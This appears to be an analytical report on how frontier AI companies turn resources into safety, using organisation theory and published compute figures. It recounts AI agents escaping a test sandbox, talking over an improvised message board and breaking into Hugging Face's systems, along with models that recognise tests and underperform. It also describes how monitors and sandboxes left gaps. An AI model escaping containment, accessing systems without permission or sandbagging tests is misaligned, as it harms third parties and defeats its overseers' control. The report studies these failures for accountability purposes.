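# How AI companies turn compute, staff and money into safety, and why they often fail to

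## Resources, safety measures and safety outcomes

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also do safety work, which covers anything meant to reduce the harm the models may do. They put more compute (computing power, chiefly specialised chips), more skilled staff and more money into this work than any other group in the field. The results are much less certain. A company can spend heavily on safety research and still run its newest model without the safeguards that the research produced, as happened in 2026.

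Money is the easiest resource to see. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Yet in the same year models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

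OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account of one such failure. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On many training runs, OpenAI was already using software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but it was not using it on the evaluations where the incident began. In late May, an internal team had also noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not know how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's technical report more bluntly, saying that OpenAI missed several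 warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents worked, and the agents got out by chaining together previously unknown flaws. That partly excuses the sandbox's failure, but not the idle monitors or OpenAI's handling of the signs from May. In the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say they think many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. This is a broad judgement, but some of the contributors work at the companies in question, and it fits the OpenAI case well.

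### What the compute and the staff do

Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Much of it goes into training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to decide which methods to try in a large training run. The rest of the compute goes into running finished models for customers and the company's own staff.

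Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion. Internal use now includes AI agents that do research and engineering. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

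Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. Its customers want more compute than it can supply, so an hour of chip time spent on a safety experiment could have gone to improving a model or serving paying customers. In September, the company did start to publish the share of its AI research compute that goes to safety work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share was about 6% in one sample week.

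Bengio and colleagues sort safety research into four areas, which cover most of what safety teams do. Risk assessment means finding out what a model can do and what it tends to do. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of this kind, ExploitGym, in which a model must attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. The company uses the results to decide which safeguards a release needs. Development includes alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. Since the incident, OpenAI's staff have been extending automatic graders that check how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for stopping safely when the task turns out to be broken. Control means watching and restraining a model as it runs, with monitors, sandboxes, limits on internet access and people on call. Societal resilience means strengthening defences in the wider world,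 for example by helping software makers fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Separately, security staff protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere.

Some safety measures need a lot of compute. OpenAI, for example, says it is putting significantly more compute into monitoring its models' reasoning. Other measures, such as a rule about who may stop a run, need almost none.

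### Resource, measure, outcome

Arguments about whether companies "invest enough in safety" often go wrong at the start, because the two sides are counting different things.

A resource is something a company can spend or assign, such as chips, working time or money. A safety measure is a safeguard, test, procedure or rule in use. A safety outcome is a change in the frequency, severity or risk of harm.

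By these definitions, headcount is only a resource. Fifty extra alignment researchers may or may not produce a good safeguard next year. A published paper is further along, since the research has produced a result that another company might use, but it doesn't protect anyone until somebody runs the method on a real model. Even a measure that is fully in use can fail to produce an outcome, as OpenAI's sandbox did when the agents got out of it.

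Counts of activity are harder to classify, and companies publish a lot of them. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, a figure that La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* repeats. Fixing vulnerabilities is a safety measure, but an outsider can't tell from the total how many of them an attacker could have used, or how many remain. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action of its internal agents beforehand, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is over 21,000 blocked actions. If the rate doubled the next month, the screening might have improved or the agents might have started behaving worse, and an outsider could not tell which from the rate alone. The rate also leaves out the most useful number, how many harmful actions got through.

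### Five steps from promise to decision

In this report, *conversion* means the route from a resource to a safety outcome. A resource can be lost at any of five steps. First, the company promises the resource. Then the safety team receives it and turns it into a result that somebody could use. Fourth, the company puts the result into use, and fifth, the result proves able to change a decision in which the company has something to lose.

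Public reporting often blurs what a company has promised and what it has delivered. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that over 100 more moves were under way. La Nación's report on the same announcement said that more than 100 people had already been reassigned, presenting as complete what Mynavi News described as still in progress.

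At the third step, some resources are lost even when everyone acts in good faith, because research often fails. Successful results can also become outdated. Bengio and colleagues point to models that can detect when they are being tested and may then perform below their abilities or conceal bad tendencies. A test that gave accurate results on an older model may therefore give misleading ones on its successor.

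OpenAI's monitors are an example of loss at the fourth step. The company had paid for them and they worked, but they did not cover the place where they were needed. Child safety is a broader example. Bengio and colleagues regard the science there as comparatively mature, and identify the constraints as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. More research money would do little for standardisation or adoption.

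A monitor that alerts engineers to a problem achieves little if nobody will stop an expensive training run in response. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had gone further, arguing that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough by itself and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. This is a notable admission from the head of a company with resources that no outside safety group can match.

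In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment. No specific incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays" to internal and external launches. Safety concerns therefore changed an expensive decision at least once, but whether the delay lowers any risk depends on what the staff get done in those weeks.

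Some arithmetic shows how the steps combine. The numbers that follow are invented and describe no real company. Suppose a company promises 100 units of some resource, say 100 staff-months. It delivers 50% of them. Of what it delivers, 40% yields a usable result. The company puts half of those results into use, and half of the safeguards now in use hold up when keeping them is costly:

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5

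Nobody in this example has behaved outrageously. A 40% success rate would be very respectable for research, and a manager could defend each of the other figures. Yet an observer who took the promised units as the final result would overstate it twentyfold. The company could raise that result from 5 units to 10 by doubling its promise to 200, by delivering everything it originally promised, or by making every safeguard hold when it becomes costly. Doubling the promise would bring the best publicity and would probably be the most expensive option.

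### What the multiplication hides

The calculation is exact only if each percentage is measured on the units that survived the previous step. Multiplying company-wide averages can give the wrong result because the steps depend on each other. Suppose two teams each receive 25 of the 50 delivered units (the numbers are again invented). One team turns 70% of its units into usable results and gets 90% of those into use, while the other manages 10% at both steps. The average rates are still 40% and 50%, which predict 10 units in use, but the true figure is about 16. If the teams' adoption rates were swapped, the averages would stay the same but the true figure would fall to 4. An outsider who knew only the company-wide averages could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how many units end up in use.

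The multiplication also assumes that safety comes in small, equal increments, but some safeguards do not work below a minimum scale. Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents. That would have provided most of the available protection if protection rose in proportion to coverage, but agents in one unmonitored area were enough to cause the breach, and they passed their discoveries on to other agents. Against this sort of failure, closing the last gaps in coverage may add more protection than all the earlier monitoring.

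Some safety measures take very few resources and have large effects. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while it attempts ExploitGym. This tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness (the software around the model) and system prompt (its standing instructions) of the ordinary ChatGPT product. OpenAI already had both, but it had left such protections off to learn what its models were capable of. That aim was reasonable, but it did not mean the surrounding environment had to lack other safeguards. The hundredfold figure should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI designed the test itself, after the incident and around that particular failure.

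For its most severe alerts, OpenAI also added a rule that the people on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule cost almost nothing to write, but it relies on expensive monitors, so budgets still matter. Without the rule, though, those monitors could raise an alarm that led to no action.

### Why outcomes are hard to observe

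Nobody can skip the five steps and measure the worst harms directly with much accuracy, first because these harms are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance of a catastrophic failure each year, and that a new safeguard halves it to 1%. The company would get through ten years without a catastrophe about 82% of the time without the safeguard and about 90% of the time with it, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence that the safeguard worked. No frontier AI company will have ten years with the same system either, because its models change every few months.

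Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened with different safety measures. OpenAI states that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, and replaying recorded behaviour through a monitor is a sensible way to check. But OpenAI also explains that, for its retrospective review, it used what the investigation had found to make its monitors better at spotting the types of behaviour involved. If the deployed system has the same tuning, the estimate makes it look better than it is. We can also only guess how the security team would have responded to the page. In late May, people at OpenAI saw part of the problem, but this did not lead to an adequate response.

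Near misses and smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, but the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look and how much they disclose. According to KTVU's account of 2026, Anthropic found three break-ins by its models after staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. In September, Google disclosed three break-ins by its Gemini model, about four months after they happened and following an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Soni reports that OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour that same month and announced that it would publish such reports regularly. Ranking companies by known incidents would penalise those that searched and published, and would put any company that had done neither at the top. Another company could compare its own figure with Anthropic's three breached organisations in 141,000 reviewed runs, but a report of no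 incidents is hard to interpret unless the company also discloses how many runs it checked.

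## What organisation theory says about turning resources into capability

Because the worst harms are too rare to count, judging a company's safety work means looking at the steps between the money and the outcome. Business scholars have studied such steps since the 1950s, mostly in manufacturing, to explain why companies with similar resources perform so differently. They use *capability* to mean something an organisation can reliably do, such as finding faults before a product ships, rather than the abilities of an AI model.

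These scholars usually measured success by profit or output. This limits how well their theories apply to AI safety, because safeguards often protect people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

### Owning a resource and getting something out of it

*The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), by the economist Edith Penrose, distinguishes a resource from the services a firm gets out of it. Two firms can own the same machine, or employ equally good engineers, and get different work from them, depending on what their managers have learned to do. Penrose also argued that this limits growth, because new managers need time alongside experienced ones before they are much use. A firm that expands too fast therefore runs short of people who know how to run it.

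Later scholars developed her work into the resource-based view, which explains a firm's success by what the firm controls. Barney's *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (1991) gives the best-known version, which assumes that firms hold different resources and that these differences last. A resource can then support a lasting advantage if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. A resource is valuable if it helps a firm exploit an opportunity or neutralise a threat, as Lockett and colleagues explain in *Development of the resource based view of the firm* (2009). Something every rival can buy therefore gives nobody a lasting lead, so chips that any rich company can order would not provide one. A team that has spent years learning how its own models misbehave might.

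Some statistical evidence supports looking inside firms. *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management* (Teece, Pisano and Shuen, 1997) cites a 1991 study by Richard Rumelt in which stable differences between industries accounted for only 8% of the variance in business units' returns. Differences between firms could explain much of the rest, but this figure doesn't show which resources caused those differences.

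The best-known objection to Barney's theory is that it is circular. Priem and Butler (2001), in *Is the resource-based view a useful perspective for strategic management research?*, argue that it isn't yet a theory, and that its imprecise definitions make it hard to draw advice from. They substitute Barney's definitions into his main claim, that valuable and rare resources give a firm an advantage. If a valuable resource is one that makes a firm more efficient or effective, and an advantage means doing something valuable that rivals are not doing, then the claim is true by definition and no evidence could count against it.

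Barney replied that almost any theory of strategy can sound circular when restated this way, and that the test is whether researchers can measure its terms separately. In *Tautology in the resource-based view* (2001), Priem and Butler stood by the charge of circularity. They added that something outside the theory determines what a resource is worth, and they say Barney agrees. Barney's defence works only for people who do measure the terms separately. Someone who calls a company's safety researchers valuable because its safeguards are good can't then use the researchers' value to explain why the safeguards are good.

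### Building what a company cannot buy

Teece, Pisano and Shuen write that IBM, Texas Instruments and Philips seem to have accumulated valuable technology and guarded it with patents and other legal rights, but that this was often not enough to win. The winners could develop products quickly and move their skills to wherever the market had gone. They call a firm's ability to combine, build and rearrange its skills as its surroundings change *dynamic capabilities*.

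Teece and colleagues argue that a firm's capability lies in its routines, meaning the way its people coordinate, learn and reorganise. What the firm already owns shapes these routines, and so does its history, since past commitments limit what it can do next. Rivals have trouble copying the routines because their parts depend on one another. United Airlines, for example, could buy the same kind of aircraft as Southwest Airlines but could not fully reproduce the way Southwest operated. A company therefore usually has to build a capability itself or buy a whole business that already has it. If Teece and colleagues are right, firms with better routines for change will do best in a fast-changing industry, even when others own more.

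The idea of a dynamic capability is hard to define precisely. Proenca and Burlamaqui (2023) want to build on it in *Schumpeterian Competition and Dynamic Capabilities*, but they decline to enter what they call the "endless debate" over its internal coherence. The idea also risks the same circular reasoning as before, because if the only sign of a dynamic capability is that the firm adapted well, the capability can't explain the adaptation.

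*Managing Firm Resources in Dynamic Environments to Create Value* (Sirmon, Hitt and Ireland, 2007) describes more concretely what managers do. Its term for this is *resource management*, and the name *resource orchestration* came later. Managers *structure* a portfolio by buying resources, developing them internally and shedding some. They *bundle* resources to maintain existing capabilities, extend them or create new ones. They then *leverage* the capabilities by identifying the ones they need, coordinating them and putting them to use. The order is only partly fixed, because results at one stage feed back into the others.

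In an AI company, structuring would include hiring researchers and assigning them chips. Bundling would include combining the researchers, chips and access to records of model behaviour into a team that can run a monitor. Leveraging would include switching the monitor on where models are likely to misbehave. In these terms, the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face incident was a failure of leveraging.

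Sirmon and colleagues treat a firm's resource portfolio as an upper limit on the value it can create at a given time. How much of that value it creates depends on its managers, so two firms with similar resources in similar conditions can get very different results. However, their paper offers propositions for others to test, and it names nine processes, so an analyst could blame one of them after almost any failure. They also define value by what customers and owners receive. A company could manage its resources superbly by that definition without protecting third parties whose systems its models might break into.

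A company can often get published research for free, but it still has to understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A firm's own research therefore produces both findings and staff who can make sense of other people's findings. This implies that a company that closes its research in a field will become worse at using what outsiders discover there, and may not notice what it is missing. The weakness is that researchers have often used research spending as a stand-in for absorptive capacity, which assumes the point in question, that money turns into understanding.

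Learning of this kind also takes time, and money is a poor substitute for it. Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool introduced the term *time compression diseconomies* in 1989 for the extra cost of building something quickly. They argued that steady research spending over several years adds more to a firm's know-how than the same total spent in a rush. As an invented example, suppose the know-how a team gains in a year equals the square root of its spending that year. Spending 100 a year for four years then yields 4 × 10 = 40, while spending all 400 in one year yields only 20.

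The square root is arbitrary. The theory's main gap is that it gives no general figure for how steep the penalty is. The penalty surely differs between writing a stop rule, which takes an afternoon, and learning how a new kind of model fails. Old estimates also may not hold in a company where AI agents run many experiments at once. Agents can shorten the time spent running experiments, but they do less to shorten the wait to see how a safeguard behaves in real use.

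### Structures that satisfy outsiders

The theories so far assume that a company wants to get some use out of its resources. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many departments, programmes and procedures exist because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as marks of a properly run organisation. The usual explanation is that they coordinate the work. An organisation without these structures loses legitimacy, and with it money and support. For example, they say organisations add safety programmes once safety becomes a public issue with its own experts and laws.

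When the structure an organisation is expected to have doesn't fit its work, strict inspection would only record the mismatch. Managers can avoid this by letting the daily work diverge from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. They leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and make inspection ceremonial. They also stop collecting awkward data, so a hospital counts the patients it treats but not the ones it cures. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

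Decoupling need not involve lying. Many of the people involved believe in the programme and work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Decoupling is also useful because it lets an organisation meet conflicting outside demands while its staff deal with cases the rules don't cover.

If the theory is right, decoupling should be most common where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan's examples are schools, government bureaucracies, and research and development units. AI safety work is also research, and its results are unusually hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan also expect organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. So when several AI companies publish similar safety frameworks (rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards), we learn little about whether their engineers work in similar ways.

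Meyer and Rowan argue from examples and do not test their theory. Boxenbaum says in *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* that many later researchers who studied the companion claim, that organisations come to resemble one another, got the causation backwards by treating the resemblance as the reason practices spread. The theory is also hard to apply to AI companies, because a safety programme that exists for show can look identical from outside to a sincere one that started six months ago. Both have staff, documents and no results, and only later observation or access to the work itself can distinguish them.

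### The capability trap

A company can also lose a capability it already has, even when its managers are sincere and its staff are good. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how this happens, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil.

The output of any process depends on how many hours people work and how capable the process is. Managers who miss a target can ask for more work, or they can free up time for improvement, which includes maintenance, training and tracing defects to their causes. Working 20% more hours might raise output by 20% while the overtime lasts. Improvement raises the output of every later hour, but the gains take months, or years in complex work such as product development, and some attempts fail. Capability also declines without maintenance.

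Organisations rarely have spare hours, so after a point people make time for the extra work by spending less on improvement. This works at first, because a machine seldom breaks down the day after someone skips its service, and an engineer who doesn't document a design finishes sooner. Eventually the neglected process deteriorates, output falls below target again, managers apply more pressure, and people cut improvement further. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*. The same feedback can help a company, because fewer breakdowns leave more time to prevent the next ones, but in most of the organisations they studied it made the process worse.

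A simplified model, much smaller than their own simulations, shows the timing. A team spends a share *s* of its time on improvement and the rest on production. Its capability is *C*:

change in C per month = g·s − d·C

output = (1 − s)·C

Here *g* is the capability that a month of full-time improvement would add, and *d* is the fraction of capability that is lost each month. Capability settles where gains and losses balance, at C = (g/d)·s. If g = 0.2 and d = 0.1, a team that spends half its time on improvement settles at a capability of 1 and an output of 0.5.

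Now its manager cuts *s* to 0.2. Capability is still 1 at first, so output jumps to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a rise of 60%. But capability then falls toward 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so output falls toward 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

| Months after the cut | Capability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 0.32 |

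Output stays above its old level for almost ten months after the cut. For about two years, the team's total output since the cut is higher than it would have been without it. A manager who changes jobs after eighteen months therefore leaves with an excellent record, even though the process is failing and output has already fallen below its old level.

If the manager's successor restores *s* to 0.5 once output has bottomed out, output drops at once from 0.32 to 0.20 and takes about five months to return to 0.32. Another cut is more tempting because lowering *s* to 0.05 would raise output from 0.32 to 0.38 before it sank towards 0.095. In the equations, *s* stays where the manager sets it, whereas in Repenning and Sterman's account, falling output creates the pressure for the next cut.

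In the model, spending more time on improvement raises long-run output only up to a point. Once capability has settled, output is 2s(1 − s), which is highest when *s* is 0.5. A team that spends 80% of its time on improvement ends up with an output of 0.32, the same as a team that spends 20%.

### Why managers misread the first rise

A manager who sees the jump from 0.5 to 0.8 has some reason to think the pressure worked. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training and process improvement. The manager sees the six-hour gain but not where four of those hours came from, so he overestimates the team's slack by a factor of three.

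The manager has now wrongly concluded that his staff weren't trying hard enough. When output falls months later, the cause is long past, and the obvious explanation is that they are slacking again. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error, because acting on the wrong diagnosis produces what looks like proof of it. The staff often make it worse by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because each overstated his progress and hoped that somebody else's problem would come out first.

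Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, add ordinary biases that would lead even a person working alone into the trap. People notice defective parts piling up on the floor more readily than the fault that produces them, which is hidden in a machine or a procedure. They prefer an hour of production, which has a fairly certain yield, to an hour of improvement, which does not. They also like to rescue work they have already paid for. Companies reinforce these biases by promoting people who save a project at the last minute over those whose projects never needed saving. Economists would call this a multitask incentive problem, in which people neglect the duties that nobody measures.

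### How good is the evidence?

The chemical company DuPont provided the nearest thing to a test. In 1991 it found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A company team built a model of the trap and turned it into a role-playing game. Players who put planned maintenance first saw costs rise and running time fall before both improved. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992.

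Repenning and Sterman compare the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993 with 23 comparable plants that had not. Their main measure, the time pumps ran between failures, rose in the adopting plants by an average of 12% each time cumulative operating experience doubled, against 5% in the others. Over three doublings, that would come to about 40% against 16%. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in the adopting plants and rose by 7% in the others.

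These are large differences, and the study is stronger than most management success stories because it has a comparison group. But Repenning and Sterman do not describe any random assignment, so the adopting plants may already have had better managers or more willing staff. They also give averages without a margin of error. The programme combined a theory, a game, training and a good deal of attention from colleagues, and we can't separate their effects from this comparison.

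BP used the same methods at its refinery in Lima, Ohio, from 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as the model predicted, and the managers carried on because they had seen this happen in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. However, there was no comparison group, and BP's announcement in 1996 that it would close the refinery gave the remaining staff a powerful reason to improve it. The published account reports $43 million of value created for a cost of $320,000, a ratio it gives as 143 to 1, but those figures give about 134 to 1.

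One team at Lima spent two weeks and $5,000 stopping the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. According to Repenning and Sterman, people on the team had known about the waste and a way to stop it for eight years, and they already had most of the equipment. They had believed that they had no time for improvement and that the problem was outside their control.

The 2002 study covers two programmes in one division of an American carmaker, both under the same executive. It draws on 64 interviews with 56 people, company records and observation. The programme to speed up manufacturing cut the average production time from about 15 days to less than one. The programme to speed up product development largely failed, and none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their work. Managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline, while the engineers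 said they had no time to learn the new tools on top of their normal jobs.

Both cases had the same executive, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to leadership. But Repenning and Sterman chose the programmes because one had succeeded and the other had failed, and they built their theory from what they found. The study therefore shows how the trap can work, but not how common it is. Safety research is probably more like the product development case, since its results also arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

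Others have since applied the idea much more widely. *The Capability Trap* (2017), a conference paper, suggests that it helps explain child abuse, the fatal collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis and the state of American health care. Because the theory fits so many failures in hindsight, it needs tests that could show it to be wrong.

### What to look for in an AI company

An outsider applying the resource-based view would pay little attention to a company's cash and chips, and would look for what its safety staff have that a rival could not buy. Detailed records of how the company's own models have misbehaved might qualify. To avoid the circular reasoning that Priem and Butler criticised, the outsider would need to assess those records before finding out whether the safeguards worked.

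An evaluator can assess a company's dynamic capabilities by timing how long staff take to produce a better safety test when a new model can recognise the old one, and by checking whether they have done this more than once. To assess resource orchestration, the evaluator can follow a single resource, such as a monitor, from start to finish, finding out who built it, who decides which runs it covers, and whose job it is to extend it when the company starts a new kind of run.

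A simple way to check a company's absorptive capacity is to pick a safety method published by outsiders and ask whether anyone at the company has reproduced it on the company's own models, and what they learned. A company that has published many safety papers but has no record of trying other people's methods would do badly on this test.

If Dierickx and Cool are right about time compression, a surge like Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work in November 2026 should add less capability than the same number of working hours spread over several years. But many of these people came from the teams that train and run the models, so they already knew the systems they were supposed to make safer.

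To detect decoupling, one would compare the written procedure with the logs of what people did, and look for decisions that a test result changed. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is some evidence that its procedures are not purely ceremonial, because the delay was a sacrifice. It would also help to know whether the people with formal authority to stop a launch have ever used it, and whether the company publishes figures that could embarrass it, such as the number of harmful actions its monitors missed.

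Useful measures of the capability trap would include the share of safety staff's time that goes into maintaining tests and monitors, the backlog of unexamined alerts, and how many people leave this work to help with a launch and how soon they return. Repenning and Sterman expect improvements to wear out faster where products and people change quickly, and frontier AI companies replace their models every few months. In the simplified model, doubling *d* halves the capability that a team can sustain with the same effort. It also halves the time before a cut begins to show, from almost ten months to about five. A company could still release a model or two in that time, so figures from a single launch could make a harmful cut look like a gain in efficiency.

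## How compute is divided between safety and other work

Compute is easier to count than skill or judgement, so it is the resource outsiders have the best chance of tracking from promise to delivery. But frontier AI companies have published very few figures on how much compute goes to safety work, and those figures measure different things.

### What the published shares measure

Anthropic has given the most precise figure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported from Anthropic's September post that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026. Some computing jobs help safety and capability equally. Anthropic counted these as capability work, according to Soni, so the 6% is a deliberately low estimate.

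The 6% figure is a share of compute that excludes serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the company's compute and infrastructure spending. If 6% of that went to safety, it would be roughly $360 million, or 4% of the total. This assumes that the July week was typical of the six months before it, which nobody outside the company knows. The 4% could also be an underestimate, because the compute that serves customers probably includes some safety measures, such as filters on what users may ask.

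One week is also a short sample for a company that trains its models in large bursts. Suppose, for illustration, that safety teams use 6 of 100 units of compute. If a big training run then adds 50 units to the total, safety's share falls to 4%, even though the safety teams still use the same amount. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would make an unusual week easier to spot.

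News reports disagree about what a second number from the same post measures. Soni, Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all give safety's share of the research that AI carried out as about 12%. If that is right, safety's share of the remaining research must have been below 6%. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives 12% as AI-driven work's share of all research compute, in which case the number would not measure safety's share at all. The three-to-one majority is weak evidence for the first reading, because all four reports drew on the same post.

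Bloomberg's account was even less accurate. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This omits that the percentages apply to only part of Anthropic's compute, and it describes all the safety work as monitoring, which is only one kind. A reader could easily conclude that safety gets up to 12% of all Anthropic's compute, three times the rough estimate above.

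OpenAI has said how much compute it moved to safety, but not what share safety now gets. According to the interview summary in *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that it had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. Safety's share would now be 8–13% if it was 3% before the move, or 15–20% if it was 10%. Without the starting share, readers can't compare OpenAI's figure with Anthropic's 6%.

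Monitoring alone might account for the whole increase. OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). An extra 20% on workloads that use between a quarter and a half of the company's compute comes to 5–10% of the total. This would be a real safety measure, but none of the increase would then go to research into new ones.

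Outsiders can estimate how much compute AI companies have better than how they divide it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has broken down the spending of three developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The percentages below are calculated from its dollar figures.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
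|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (see above) | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from the documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. None of the categories separates safety from other research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* doesn't separate it either, because it estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving models combined. The public still depends on what companies choose to publish to learn how much compute goes to safety.

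### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment. The team's job was to find ways to control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. Ten months later it disbanded the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work.

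The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's compute as it bought more. The pledge also had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

Some invented numbers show how much these readings differ. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year, and that its total supply then doubled annually, to 200, 400 and 800 units.

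| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 supply each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, safety would get about 5% of the compute the company would use over the period, and only 2.5% in the last year. On the least generous reading, a team that received 1% in its first year was exactly on schedule.

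OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter, and Kahn's sources said that Superalignment got far less than the pledge implied. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known internally as "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, but the sources said that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. In December 2023, the team published one set of experiments, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

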